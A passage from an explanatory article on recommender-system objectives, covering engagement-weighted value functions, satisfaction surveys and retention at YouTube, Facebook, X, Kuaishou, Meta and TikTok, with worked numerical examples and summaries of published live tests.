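# Satisfaction surveys, user retention and "meaningful interactions" as objectives for recommender systems

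## What is a recommender system's objective, and what makes one "after the fact"?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or songs, for each user. Examples include Facebook's feed, YouTube's homepage, the rows of films on Netflix and the product suggestions on Amazon. Each chooses from far more items than anyone could look through, so it needs a rule for ranking them. The rule comes from an objective, a quantity the company can measure and its engineers build the software to increase.

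On social media that quantity has mostly been engagement, which means a user's actions on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching. Since about 2012 the large platforms have added signals meant to capture something more lasting, by surveying people about what they have just seen and tracking whether they come back. In 2018 Facebook began to rank by a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments, shares and replies that it called "meaningful social interactions". Judging whether any of these changes helped requires knowing where in the system an objective is applied and how long the evidence for it takes to arrive.

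### How a feed gets made

Most platforms keep their ranking code private, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a common design, pieced together from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower position. A fast, rough procedure then picks the candidates, perhaps 500 out of millions. A slower one predicts how the user would respond to each candidate and turns the predictions into a score. The platform then reshuffles the ranking somewhat for variety and shows the user the top items.

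*How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) explains these steps at Facebook, where all three worked, using an imaginary user named Juan. Since Juan last logged in, one friend has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel and another a video of a morning run. A page he follows has posted an article on the Milky Way, and a cooking group has four new sourdough recipes. With everything else from his friends, groups and pages, more than a thousand posts are waiting. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500, which leaves time to run larger neural networks on each one. The networks separately estimate how likely Juan is to like a post, comment on it and so on. These estimates can rank posts differently. For example, Juan may be more likely to like the running video than the Milky Way article, but more likely to comment on the article.

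The formula that settles such conflicts is the value function (some companies say "value model" or "scoring function"). At its core is a weighted sum:

$V(u,i)=\sum_a w_a \Pr(a \mid u,i)$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the item and $a$ runs over the possible actions. $\Pr(a \mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $a$ on seeing the item, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives that action. A machine learning model estimates the probabilities from records of past behavior and is judged only on their accuracy. The company expresses its preferences through the weights.

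Outsiders rarely see real weights, but X (formerly Twitter) published its own in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists a like at 0.5, a repost at about 1, a follow at 4, a reply at 5 and a copied link at about 20. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which walks through the same code, counts about sixty predictions per post, some with negative weights. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. The weight of −234 on reporting a post therefore doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as some people soon claimed.

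In an invented example, post A has a 10 percent chance of a like from a viewer and a 1 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. Post B has only a 4 percent chance of a like but a 3 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 and ranks above A. If there is also a 1-in-2,000 chance that the viewer reports B, that lowers its score by 234 × 0.0005, or about 0.12, to about 0.05, and B ranks below A.

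Platforms also adjust the sum. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score, and posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75 percent. Other platforms add terms for suspected low-quality news or pages built to carry ads, which is why Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimizes solely for engagement.

Finally, the system logs what the user does with the items on the screen and uses those records to train its next round of predictions. The log therefore contains almost no information about the hundreds of posts that Juan did not see.

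### What platforms can measure

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines terms for these measures, following a workshop with participants from seven large platforms and several universities. Besides engagement, the terms include retention, which is whether and how often users choose to come back. Companies measure retention by daily active users, sessions, or the time until a user's next visit. A quality metric is a score for an item that is the same for every user, such as a spam or clickbait score.

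Item-level surveys contain questions about a single item, such as "Was this video worth your time?", while user-level surveys cover a person's overall experience, attitudes or well-being. Platforms show item-level surveys to a small random sample of viewers, which is an advantage over likes and comments, most of which come from a small minority of users. However, several workshop participants found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar.

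Survey answers from a sample of users also can't be used directly to rank a video for somebody who never saw the survey. Companies therefore train a model to predict how each user would have answered, and they can include that prediction in the value function alongside the probability of a like. The prediction is a proxy, an early and plentiful signal that stands in for a late or rare one. It can be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for roughly 4 percent of the variation.

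Companies test the effect of a change to the system with A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to two versions and compare the results. A holdout is a longer A/B test in which a random group of users stays on an older version, often for months, while everyone else gets the new features.

### Four things "maximize" can mean

When someone says that a platform maximizes something, the claim may concern any of four levels, which Cunningham and colleagues separate as follows.

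| Level | What the company uses it for | Time span | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Setting targets for a team or the whole firm | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that break the rules |
| Team goal | Comparing users who got a team's changes with a holdout who did not | 6 to 12 months | Difference in daily active users, in items seen, in quality |
| Launch test | Deciding whether to release a feature | 1 to 2 weeks | Difference in clicks, in items seen, in quality |
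| Value function | Scoring one item for one user | Immediate | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

The claim that YouTube optimizes satisfaction has some support as a statement of the company's aim. YouTube's own account of the system, *Recommendations*, gives its purpose as "relevant and satisfying viewing experiences". In February 2026 Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, told a Los Angeles jury in a trial over social media addiction that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time". The plaintiff's lawyer pointed to an older company goal of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026).

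A company can sincerely aim at satisfaction while the value function that ranks its videos mostly rewards watch time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives YouTube's main ranking quantity as expected watch time, with zero for a video the user ignores and one minute for a video the user abandons after a minute. On that measure alone, a twenty-minute video that the viewer half regrets ranks above a four-minute video that answered the viewer's question. Cunningham and colleagues note that YouTube also uses predicted survey answers in ranking, so satisfaction counts too, but how much depends on the weights.

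The two middle levels get less attention but may matter more. Suppose engineers add a survey term to the value function, but managers release only changes that raise clicks within two weeks. Any change that raises satisfaction but lowers clicks will fail its launch test, and the weight on the survey term will stay small. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, an expert report from March 2025, describes product teams whose rewards depend on short-term gains in usage. It recommends that platforms publish the measures they use to judge those teams, as well as the weights in the formula.

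### Why clicks mislead

The standard example is clickbait, which Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014) described as headlines that urge people to click without telling them much about what they will find. These posts got many clicks, so the ranking system moved them higher and showed them to more people, who also clicked. But when Facebook surveyed users, 80 percent of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

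Readers' behavior gave evidence both for and against clickbait. They clicked on the articles, but PBS's *Facebook continues to battle click-bait* (2014) reported that they left shortly after opening them. Fortune (2016) described Facebook's dilemma as a choice between what people do and what they say they want. People may give the respectable answer in a survey and go on clicking, but the quick exits were also behavior, and they supported the survey answers. Clicks and exits can differ in this way because readers click before seeing the article, based on a headline the publisher wrote to get the click, and leave after seeing it.

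Facebook first tried to reduce clickbait by demoting posts that people clicked and then quickly left to return to the feed. This helped, but Facebook acknowledged in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) that pages were still relying on clickbait headlines. YouTube had moved from clicks toward watch time in 2012 for a similar reason.

The platform employees at the workshop thought that more demanding actions, such as long comments, bookmarks and follows, were better evidence than clicks of whether a user would stay. But publishers can manufacture these actions too. ByteByteGo's *How to Fight Clickbait* describes a post that gets replies despite offering very little, because it opens by telling readers to comment "DONE" if they are real engineers.

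Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook holdout experiment in which the harm from clickbait took more than a month to show. The company gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. The most important of the missing terms penalized clickbait and ad-filled pages. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A launch decision based on a two-week test, or on the one-month figures, would probably have favored clickbait.

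### Judgments after the fact

An ex post objective (Latin for "from afterwards") scores a recommendation by what the user says or does after it has had its effect. A click doesn't qualify because it happens before the user has seen the item. Qualifying signals differ mainly in how long they take to arrive.

Some after-the-fact signals arrive within seconds, as when a viewer finishes a video and gives it four stars, or opens a link and comes straight back. The viewer now knows the item, and the signal is about that item alone, so engineers can learn from it directly. But the viewer cannot yet know whether the repair shown in the video will work, or whether the evening was well spent.

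A platform has to wait hours or days to see whether a user returns. The same is true of user-level surveys that ask people at the start of a session about the previous one. By then the user can judge the whole session, but the platform can't tell which recommendation, if any, led to the response. Juan may have come back on Tuesday because of the sourdough recipes, a message from a friend, or habit. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, platforms fall back on engagement mainly because there is no good way to trace a single ranking decision to its long-term result.

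A holdout takes months and evaluates an entire version of the system. *Better Feeds* asks for holdouts of twelve months or more, longer than the six to twelve that Cunningham and colleagues give as typical for team goals. User-level surveys about well-being also belong at this end of the scale, as does regret. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats regret or a loss of self-control among a meaningful number of users as a sign that the design has failed them.

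None of these later signals exists when the system has to choose, which at Facebook is the second or so that the feed takes to load. They reach the value function only through proxies. A company can predict the survey answer, or it can look for the weights on likes, comments and watch time that lead to the most retention. According to Thorburn and colleagues, Google and LinkedIn have set weights by algorithm in this second way. This is hard to do well because experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations. Ordinary usage records are also hard to learn from, because they mix up the effect of the feed with differences between the people who use it.

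Even if measurement were free, a platform would face a trade-off in deciding how long to wait before asking users for their judgment. Someone who has followed a year of guitar lessons can say whether the lessons taught them anything, but a year is also long enough for the recommendations to change the person. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay mentions that a system which tries out new kinds of content may lead the user to acquire new interests. When a system's choices change what a user wants, believes or approves of, this is called preference influence.

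The guitar student might drift, one suggestion at a time, into videos about celebrity feuds, and after a year sincerely give them five stars and come back every night. A year earlier, the same student might have been dismayed by this outcome. *Long-Term User Value* defines its subject by people's deliberate, forward-looking aspirations, which would favor the earlier student's view, whereas an ex post objective counts the later ratings. By then the student knows far more about what the videos are like, but the recommender has also partly shaped the student's judgment. It is therefore unclear how much the student's approval should count as evidence that the system has served them well.

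## How did YouTube build satisfaction surveys into its recommendations?

YouTube ranked videos mainly by clicks until 2012, then by watch time, and a few years later began asking viewers to rate what they had seen. It made each change after its engineers noticed videos that did well on the existing measure but gave viewers little. Because viewers can love a false video and rate it highly, YouTube also added a judgment that doesn't come from viewers.

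### From clicks to watch time

In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow explains the first change with the example of a tennis fan who wants Wimbledon highlights but clicks on several videos of people talking about the match before finding the footage. All of these videos count equally by clicks, but the fan watches the highlights for twenty minutes and each of the others for only a few seconds, so watch time distinguishes the highlights from the rest.

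Goodrow had proposed watch time to YouTube's leaders in an email in September 2011. Persuading them took six months, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, an essay on a personal blog that follows a book by the investor John Doerr. The reasoning was that people who watch longer are more satisfied, a satisfied audience brings in advertising, and advertising brings in more people to make videos. The new system launched in March 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 percent.

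YouTube kept the ranking change despite the drop in views, so it also had to change how it defined success. Later that year, its leaders set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, ten times the level at the time, and YouTube reached it in October 2016.

But watch time doesn't show whether viewers spent that time well. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when a language lesson or a cooking tutorial would have been a better use of the time. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports a harsher complaint from critics inside and outside the company, that the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

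### Asking viewers what they thought

A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". The first detailed account was *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017), a Reuters report that Arab News carried. It describes a feature, introduced in January 2017, that used survey answers to predict which videos a person would rank among the best they had watched recently.

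Jim McFadden, the engineer whose recommendation engine had made the watch-time launch possible, traced the idea to a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. McFadden had watched it on YouTube and thought it was very good, but the company's data didn't show how much he liked it. He also worried that too many people felt they had wasted their evenings on sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials.

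By then, YouTube was surveying nearly 10 percent of its users. One version asked people to rate a video they had watched in the past week on a five-point scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". The delay gives viewers some distance from the video, and the wording invites them to compare it with everything else they watched that week, which is a higher bar than whether it was worth their time. YouTube reduced the emphasis on thumbs up and thumbs down because people press those buttons for many reasons.

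Maximizing viewing time remained YouTube's chief goal even after the change, according to the Reuters report. In 2019 Bergen and Shaw described two newer internal metrics. One was total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify viewing that did more than keep people on their phones, but YouTube had not yet settled how to calculate it. Their sources said that these metrics also affected search results, advertising and payments to video makers. Corporate metrics of this kind also helped determine staff pay, so a quality measure used this way would influence company and team goals as well as the ranking of videos.

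### How valued watchtime works

Valued watchtime, the time people spend on videos they consider valuable, is the measure YouTube has explained most fully. According to Goodrow's post, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and then asks why they gave that rating, for instance whether a highly rated video was inspirational or meaningful. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as valued watchtime.

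Like other platforms, YouTube trains a model on survey answers to predict how everyone else would respond. It tests the model on answers left out of the training, because a model could match the answers it was trained on just by memorizing them. But the test answers also come from people who chose to respond, so the test doesn't show how accurate the predictions are for people who ignore surveys and may feel differently.

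YouTube has not published the formula in which it uses these predictions. The simplest version multiplies three of them:

$\text{expected valued minutes} = \Pr(\text{click}) \times E[\text{minutes} \mid \text{click}] \times \Pr(\text{4 or 5 stars} \mid \text{click})$

Here are two invented videos competing for the same place on a viewer's homepage.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 10% | 6% |
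| Minutes watched after a click | 8 | 7 |
| Chance of four or five stars | 40% | 80% |
| Expected minutes | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Expected valued minutes | 0.32 | 0.336 |

Video A scores higher on clicks and has nearly twice the watch time, but Video B scores slightly higher on valued watchtime. If the model had put A's chance of a high rating at 43 percent instead of 40, A would have come first, and predictions of survey answers are rarely that precise.

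The multiplication also assumes that people who like a video watch it no longer than people who don't. Suppose the 40 percent who like A stay for 12 minutes and the others leave after a little over 5, which still averages 8. A's valued minutes are then 0.10 × 0.40 × 12 = 0.48. B could not match that even if everyone who clicked on it gave it five stars, because its total watch time is only 0.42 minutes. So a system meant to reward valued time has to predict how long satisfied viewers will stay, as well as how many there will be.

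### Putting satisfaction into the ranking

Google's engineers published a fuller design in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019), which describes the system that picks the videos YouTube suggests beside the one already playing. For each of a few hundred candidates, a neural network predicts two groups of behaviors, which the engineers call engagement (clicks and time spent) and satisfaction (likes, dismissals and ratings).

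To predict all of these together, engineers usually give a network one shared body and a separate output for each prediction. This works well when the predictions are related, but when they are only loosely related, as clicks and ratings can be, learning one may make the other less accurate. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide part of the network into several smaller networks, called experts. Each prediction has its own gate, a small component that learns how much to take from each expert. The click and rating predictions can then share what is useful to both and keep the rest separate.

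People click on the first suggestion partly because it comes first, so a model trained on raw click logs will overestimate the appeal of videos shown near the top. It will then rank those videos highly again, and they will collect more clicks. To break this loop, the engineers added a small side network that takes the position as input and learns its effect, so that the main network can estimate the appeal of the video itself.

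In the last step, the engineers combine the predictions into one score by what they call weighted multiplication. They tune the weights by hand for the best results on both engagement and satisfaction, but don't give their values. One way to weight a product is to raise each prediction to a power, and the choice of power can change which of the two videos above ranks first. If expected minutes are left unchanged and the chance of a high rating is raised to the power $w$, then $w=1$ gives the scores in the table, where B narrowly wins. With $w=0.5$, A wins by 0.51 to 0.38, and with $w=2$, B wins by 0.27 to 0.13. The order changes at about $w=0.93$.

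The nonprofit Mozilla cites this design in support of its view that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. The design confirms that engagement counts, but without the weights, nobody outside the company can tell whether engagement or satisfaction usually has more influence. The live tests don't settle this either. Zhao and colleagues report significant improvements on YouTube, but they tested different ways of building the network and correcting for position, and didn't compare a system that uses satisfaction with one that doesn't.

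### Predicted ratings as a reward

A later experiment at Google did make that comparison. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2022) worked on a large, unnamed commercial platform whose surveys closely resemble YouTube's. Their recommender uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which choices lead to the highest total of a number called the reward.

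A network called the policy reads a user's history and gives every available item a probability of being the next recommendation. Engineers then train it on logs of past recommendations, using an algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE. If a recommendation led to a large reward, the training makes similar choices more probable. The reward includes what happened later in the user's history, with less weight on more distant events:

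$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward for recommendation $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, normally below 1. Since the logs come from older versions of the system, training also adjusts for how much more or less often the new policy would make each choice.

Engineers normally build this reward from engagement alone. Christakopoulou and colleagues argue that engagement misses much of what users think. They examined more than two million survey answers and found that people who gave higher ratings usually finished more of the item. But people who finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently.

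There were too few survey answers to add them directly to the reward. Only about 2 percent of users responded to a survey, and there was roughly one answer for every few thousand interactions. The researchers therefore added a second part to the network, which predicts the chance that a given user would give a given item four or five stars. This part uses what the policy has learned about users and items, but training it does not change those shared parts of the network. The policy trains on engagement alone until the predictions are good enough to use.

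Most of the answers were favorable, so a model could have scored well by predicting a favorable answer every time. To prevent this, the researchers gave unfavorable answers three to five times the weight in training, then corrected the predictions to match the true proportions. A model given only the user's history and context predicted ratings as well as one given only the item, its creator and the time spent on it. A model given all of this information did better.

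They then multiplied the engagement reward by a function of the predicted chance $\hat p$:

$\tilde R_t = R^{e}_t \times h(\hat p_t), \qquad h(\hat p) = \hat p \text{ if } \hat p > 0.75, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$

If minutes watched are the engagement reward for the two invented videos, eight minutes on A, which has a 40 percent chance of a high rating, earn nothing because of the cutoff. Seven minutes on B, which has an 80 percent chance, earn 7 × 0.8 = 5.6. Without the cutoff, A would have earned 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, so the policy would still have been rewarded for recommending it. The researchers tested a version without the cutoff, and it reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

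The 75 percent cutoff could prevent the policy from learning much about what harsh raters enjoy. When someone rarely gives more than three stars, the model will learn to predict low ratings for them. If their predicted chance of a high rating almost never passes the cutoff, nearly everything they watch earns a reward of zero.

The live test ran for more than a month on randomly assigned users. The control group used the same recommender, but with a reward based only on engagement.

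| Measure | Change against engagement-only reward |
|---|---|
| Five-star answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfied engagement | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

These are relative changes, so for every 10,000 one- and two-star answers in the control group, there were about 9,811 in the test group. The changes are small, but the researchers had altered only one of several programs that propose candidates, and a separate ranking system still decided what people saw. Changing the ranking might have had a larger effect.

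"Satisfied engagement" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Survey answers were too rare to measure the result precisely, so the researchers combined engagement with predictions from a second model, built separately from the one in the reward. Both models were trained on survey answers, so they may share some of the same errors. The researchers suspect that one of their design choices worked better because it matched how the second model had been trained. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are more convincing evidence because the reward model used none of them, and likes rose while dislikes and dismissals fell. But all of these measures concern single items, and the researchers don't report whether users came back more often or were happier with the platform as a whole.

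Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues first presented this work at a 2021 workshop. The conference version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), reported the same live results.

### Do the feedback buttons work?

Viewers can also complain without a survey by pressing "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" under a suggestion, disliking a video, or deleting it from their watch history. Two independent tests of these controls reached conclusions that look quite different.

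In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) ran 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics (the alt-right, antitheism, the political left and the political right), then tried to remove the topic from its recommendations by repeating one method 40 times. Once the accounts had watched the videos, 20 to 37 percent of their homepage suggestions were on the topic. Clicking "Not interested" then removed 88 percent of these on average, compared with 77 percent for deleting videos from the watch history and 49 percent for clicking "Don't recommend channel".

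None of the methods had a significant effect on the suggestions beside a playing video. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the accounts always collected those suggestions beside a video on the unwanted topic. Someone who opens a video about politics may well want others like it, whatever buttons they have pressed before.

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes an experiment with real people, part of a project in which 22,722 volunteers shared data on about 568 million recommended videos. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button. For some volunteers, clicking the button activated one of YouTube's four controls in the background. For a randomly chosen control group, it did nothing. Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, one rejected and one recommended later, and counted the recommendation as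 bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Even the most effective control prevented less than half of the bad recommendations, and "Not interested", which had worked best in the other test, barely helped.

The two tests probably got different results because the automated accounts pressed the button up to 40 times on a single topic and watched nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they felt like it and kept using YouTube as usual, so their later viewing could outweigh the complaint. Mozilla's result is therefore a better guide to what an ordinary user can expect, while the other test shows that the system can respond strongly to a persistent user. Mozilla concludes that YouTube isn't very interested in what its users want, but the controls could also be weak because the system gives one press little weight against years of viewing.

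Many people never use the buttons. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44 percent of American users did not know that "Not interested" existed. Placement also affects how often people give feedback. After Mozilla excluded the heaviest users of the feedback tools, volunteers who could see its one-click button gave feedback about 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 times for those who could not.

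### Satisfied viewers of false videos

Better surveys and buttons would help viewers who dislike what YouTube recommends, but they don't address the problem of viewers who like a video claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. If a viewer calls such a video one of the best of the week, the system will recommend it and similar videos more widely, as YouTube executives acknowledged to Reuters in 2017. Goodrow said the company would love the satisfaction measure to push such videos down, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things".

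Jacob Groshek, a Boston University researcher, warned in the same report that the approach could reinforce flawed beliefs people already held. Guillaume Chaslot, who had worked on YouTube's recommendations until 2013, said users were "not asking YouTube to optimize for truth." He wanted the company to release data to researchers but doubted it would act before public anger grew severe.

An extremist channel can get very good ratings because the people who rate its videos are mostly people who chose to watch them. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher whom Bergen and Shaw interviewed, gave the example of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Ratings can also be misleadingly low. In December 2018, large numbers of viewers disliked YouTube's own year-in-review video to protest against the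 company's policies.

Goodrow conceded the problem again in the 2021 post, giving the example of people who are very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Human evaluators, following public guidelines, judge whether a video is inaccurate or misleading, intolerant, or potentially harmful, and medical doctors and other experts help with health videos. YouTube trains classifiers to reproduce these judgments and applies them to every video on the site. It demotes any video they class as "borderline", meaning close to breaking the rules but not breaking them. For news and information, it also promotes videos that score well for authority. These judgments can outweigh clicks, watch time and survey answers, so if video B in the earlier example were a flat-earth film, YouTube would demote it despite its 80 percent chance of a high rating.

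YouTube used such overrides before it introduced the surveys. It stopped recommending racy and violent videos in 2011 and began to demote sensational tabloid content in 2015. In January 2019 it extended the approach to phony miracle cures, flat-earth claims and blatant falsehoods about events such as 9/11. YouTube announced this change in *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube* and expected it to affect less than 1 percent of its videos.

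Goodrow's post credits this demotion with a 70 percent fall in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The figure excludes viewing through searches, subscriptions and links from other sites, and the post says that borderline content now gets most of its views from sources other than those recommendations. If such recommendations had supplied 40 of every 100 hours of borderline viewing, for example, a 70 percent cut would have lowered the total by 28 percent, assuming that nobody looked for the videos elsewhere. The figure also excludes any borderline videos that YouTube's classifiers fail to identify. By March 2021 the demotion applied in every country where YouTube operates, according to its fact sheet *How YouTube recommends videos*, which gives a goal of keeping recommended views of borderline videos below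 0.5 percent.

The post argues that YouTube loses little by this, since surveys show that borderline videos satisfy only a very small portion of viewers. That is a reason not to show the videos to everyone, but a personalized system can find the few viewers who will enjoy them. A low average rating across all viewers therefore does little to stop the system from recommending borderline videos to people who would give them five stars, which is why YouTube needs the classifiers.

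According to YouTube's post, demoting tabloid videos raised watch time by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with not limiting them. The post gives no figure for the first two weeks, so it does not show whether the change would have passed an ordinary launch test.

As of June 2026, YouTube's *Recommendations* page still lists satisfaction surveys among the feedback it uses, alongside viewing behavior, likes, dislikes and subscriptions, but doesn't give their weights. According to the page, YouTube also considers a channel's reputation and quality, and external evaluators help it understand how an average viewer might see a video. A help page for video makers, *YouTube's Recommendation System*, lists two goals for the algorithm: to help viewers find videos they want to watch, and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The surveys described here can't fully measure long-term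 satisfaction, because viewers are judging a single video they watched in the past few days.

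## What happened when newer systems ranked by predicted survey answers?

Since 2024, engineers at Kuaishou, Meta and TikTok have published designs that use predicted survey answers to rank short videos, along with results from live tests. They have disclosed more than YouTube has about its own surveys, including how the designs affected the time people spent.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. In January 2026, Meta explained how it uses a "User True Interest Survey" for Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), from another group at Meta, tested a survey question about coming back. *USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), from TikTok, used surveys mainly to find videos that people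 did not want to see.

| Survey | What users are asked | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| EASQ (Kuaishou) | "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Satisfied, dissatisfied, uncertain |
| User True Interest Survey (Meta) | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Five-point scale |
| Retentive Relevance (Meta) | How likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like this | Five points, from very unlikely to very likely |
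| USM, satisfaction (TikTok) | Whether they liked a video they recently saw | Like, neither, don't like |
| USM, suitability (TikTok) | Whether the video is suitable for TikTok | Yes, no, only for over-18s, followed by a reason |

The companies also ask at different moments. Kuaishou shows its question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that the answer is based on some viewing. People who swipe away after two seconds therefore never get to rate the video. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their question after randomly chosen videos, including skipped ones.

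### Learning from one view in 10,000

Kuaishou shows its survey question on about 0.5 percent of video views, and fewer than 2 percent of the people who see it respond, so fewer than one view in 10,000 gets an answer. TikTok reports a similar scarcity. But every view produces a record of what the user did, so if engineers simply mixed the two kinds of data, the survey answers would have almost no influence on training.

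Kuaishou's earlier solution, described in *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), first trained a separate model on answers to a yes-or-no version of the question, then used its predictions as substitute answers for all the other views. In the survey data, people were dissatisfied with many videos they had watched long enough to count as a click, so the model also helped sort each user's history into satisfying and unsatisfying clicks. In a seven-day test, the system raised both watch time and the ratio of positive to negative feedback. Li and colleagues object that a separately trained model can't keep adapting to new answers.

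EASQ learns from the answers as they arrive. Its ranking network has a shared base with two branches on top, a main branch that learns from behavior and a survey branch that learns from answers. The survey also gets a small part of the base to itself, through a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) that is common in work on language models. A layer in the base multiplies its input $x$ by a large grid of numbers, $W_0$. LoRA adds a second calculation with two much thinner grids, $A$ and $B$:

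$h = W_0x, \qquad h_{\text{survey}} = BAx$

If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. Two grids that are 8 wide contain only 16,000 in total, which is a more realistic number to learn from scarce survey answers. Both branches receive $h$ and $h_{\text{survey}}$, but errors in predicting behavior do not change $A$ and $B$, and errors in predicting survey answers do not change $W_0$. The large volume of behavioral data therefore can't overwrite what the network has learned from the survey, and a few odd answers can't destabilize the base.

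With this arrangement alone, the survey would reach the main branch only as extra input. Li and colleagues therefore add a preference loss, adapted from a method for training chatbots on pairs of replies of which people preferred one. Here the pairs are videos, one with a better survey answer (+) than the other (−). If $\hat y$ is the main branch's score and $\hat s$ the survey branch's score, training tries to reduce

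$L=-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\hat y^{+}}{\hat s^{+}}-\log\frac{\hat y^{-}}{\hat s^{-}}\right]\right)$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls when the main branch raises the better-rated video relative to the other. The push is stronger if the survey branch already puts the two videos far apart, but not by much. Suppose the main branch scores them equally. If the survey branch gives the better-rated video twice the score of the other, the push is only about 3 percent stronger than if it scored them equally too.

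After training, only the main branch ranks the videos. Li and colleagues tested different weights on the preference loss and measured how well the resulting rankings matched survey answers. Increasing the weight improved the match up to a point, then worsened it. They suggest that too much weight on the survey made the system lose what it could learn from behavior.

The live test ran for seven days on 5.1 percent of traffic, in two parts of the platform that Li and colleagues do not identify.

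| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Li and colleagues interpret the gains in time as "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization". A week is too short to distinguish the two, since the harm from clickbait in Facebook's holdout took more than a month to show. Time in the app rose eight to ten times as much as retention, which suggests that people mostly stayed longer on each visit rather than visiting much more often. The control group used the old network without the survey branch, so some of the improvement may have come from the new network's larger size.

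Besides collecting more survey answers, Kuaishou has tried to correct errors in its behavioral predictions. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, He and colleagues (2026) train on behavior alone but give more weight to videos on which the behavioral predictions conflict, such as a high chance of a long view and a low chance of a like. They use questionnaires to check the result. *DrEM* (2026) describes another correction, which raised follows by 1.197 percent when added to a ranker trained on behavior, but by only 0.460 percent when added to EASQ. The researchers say the gain was smaller because training on the survey had already removed some of the errors.

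### Matching people's interests on Reels

Meta shows its True Interest Survey in a random sample of viewing sessions. It collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for who gets asked and who responds. The survey question is about interests, and Meta's research found that a match depends on sound, production style, mood and the viewer's motivation as well as topic.

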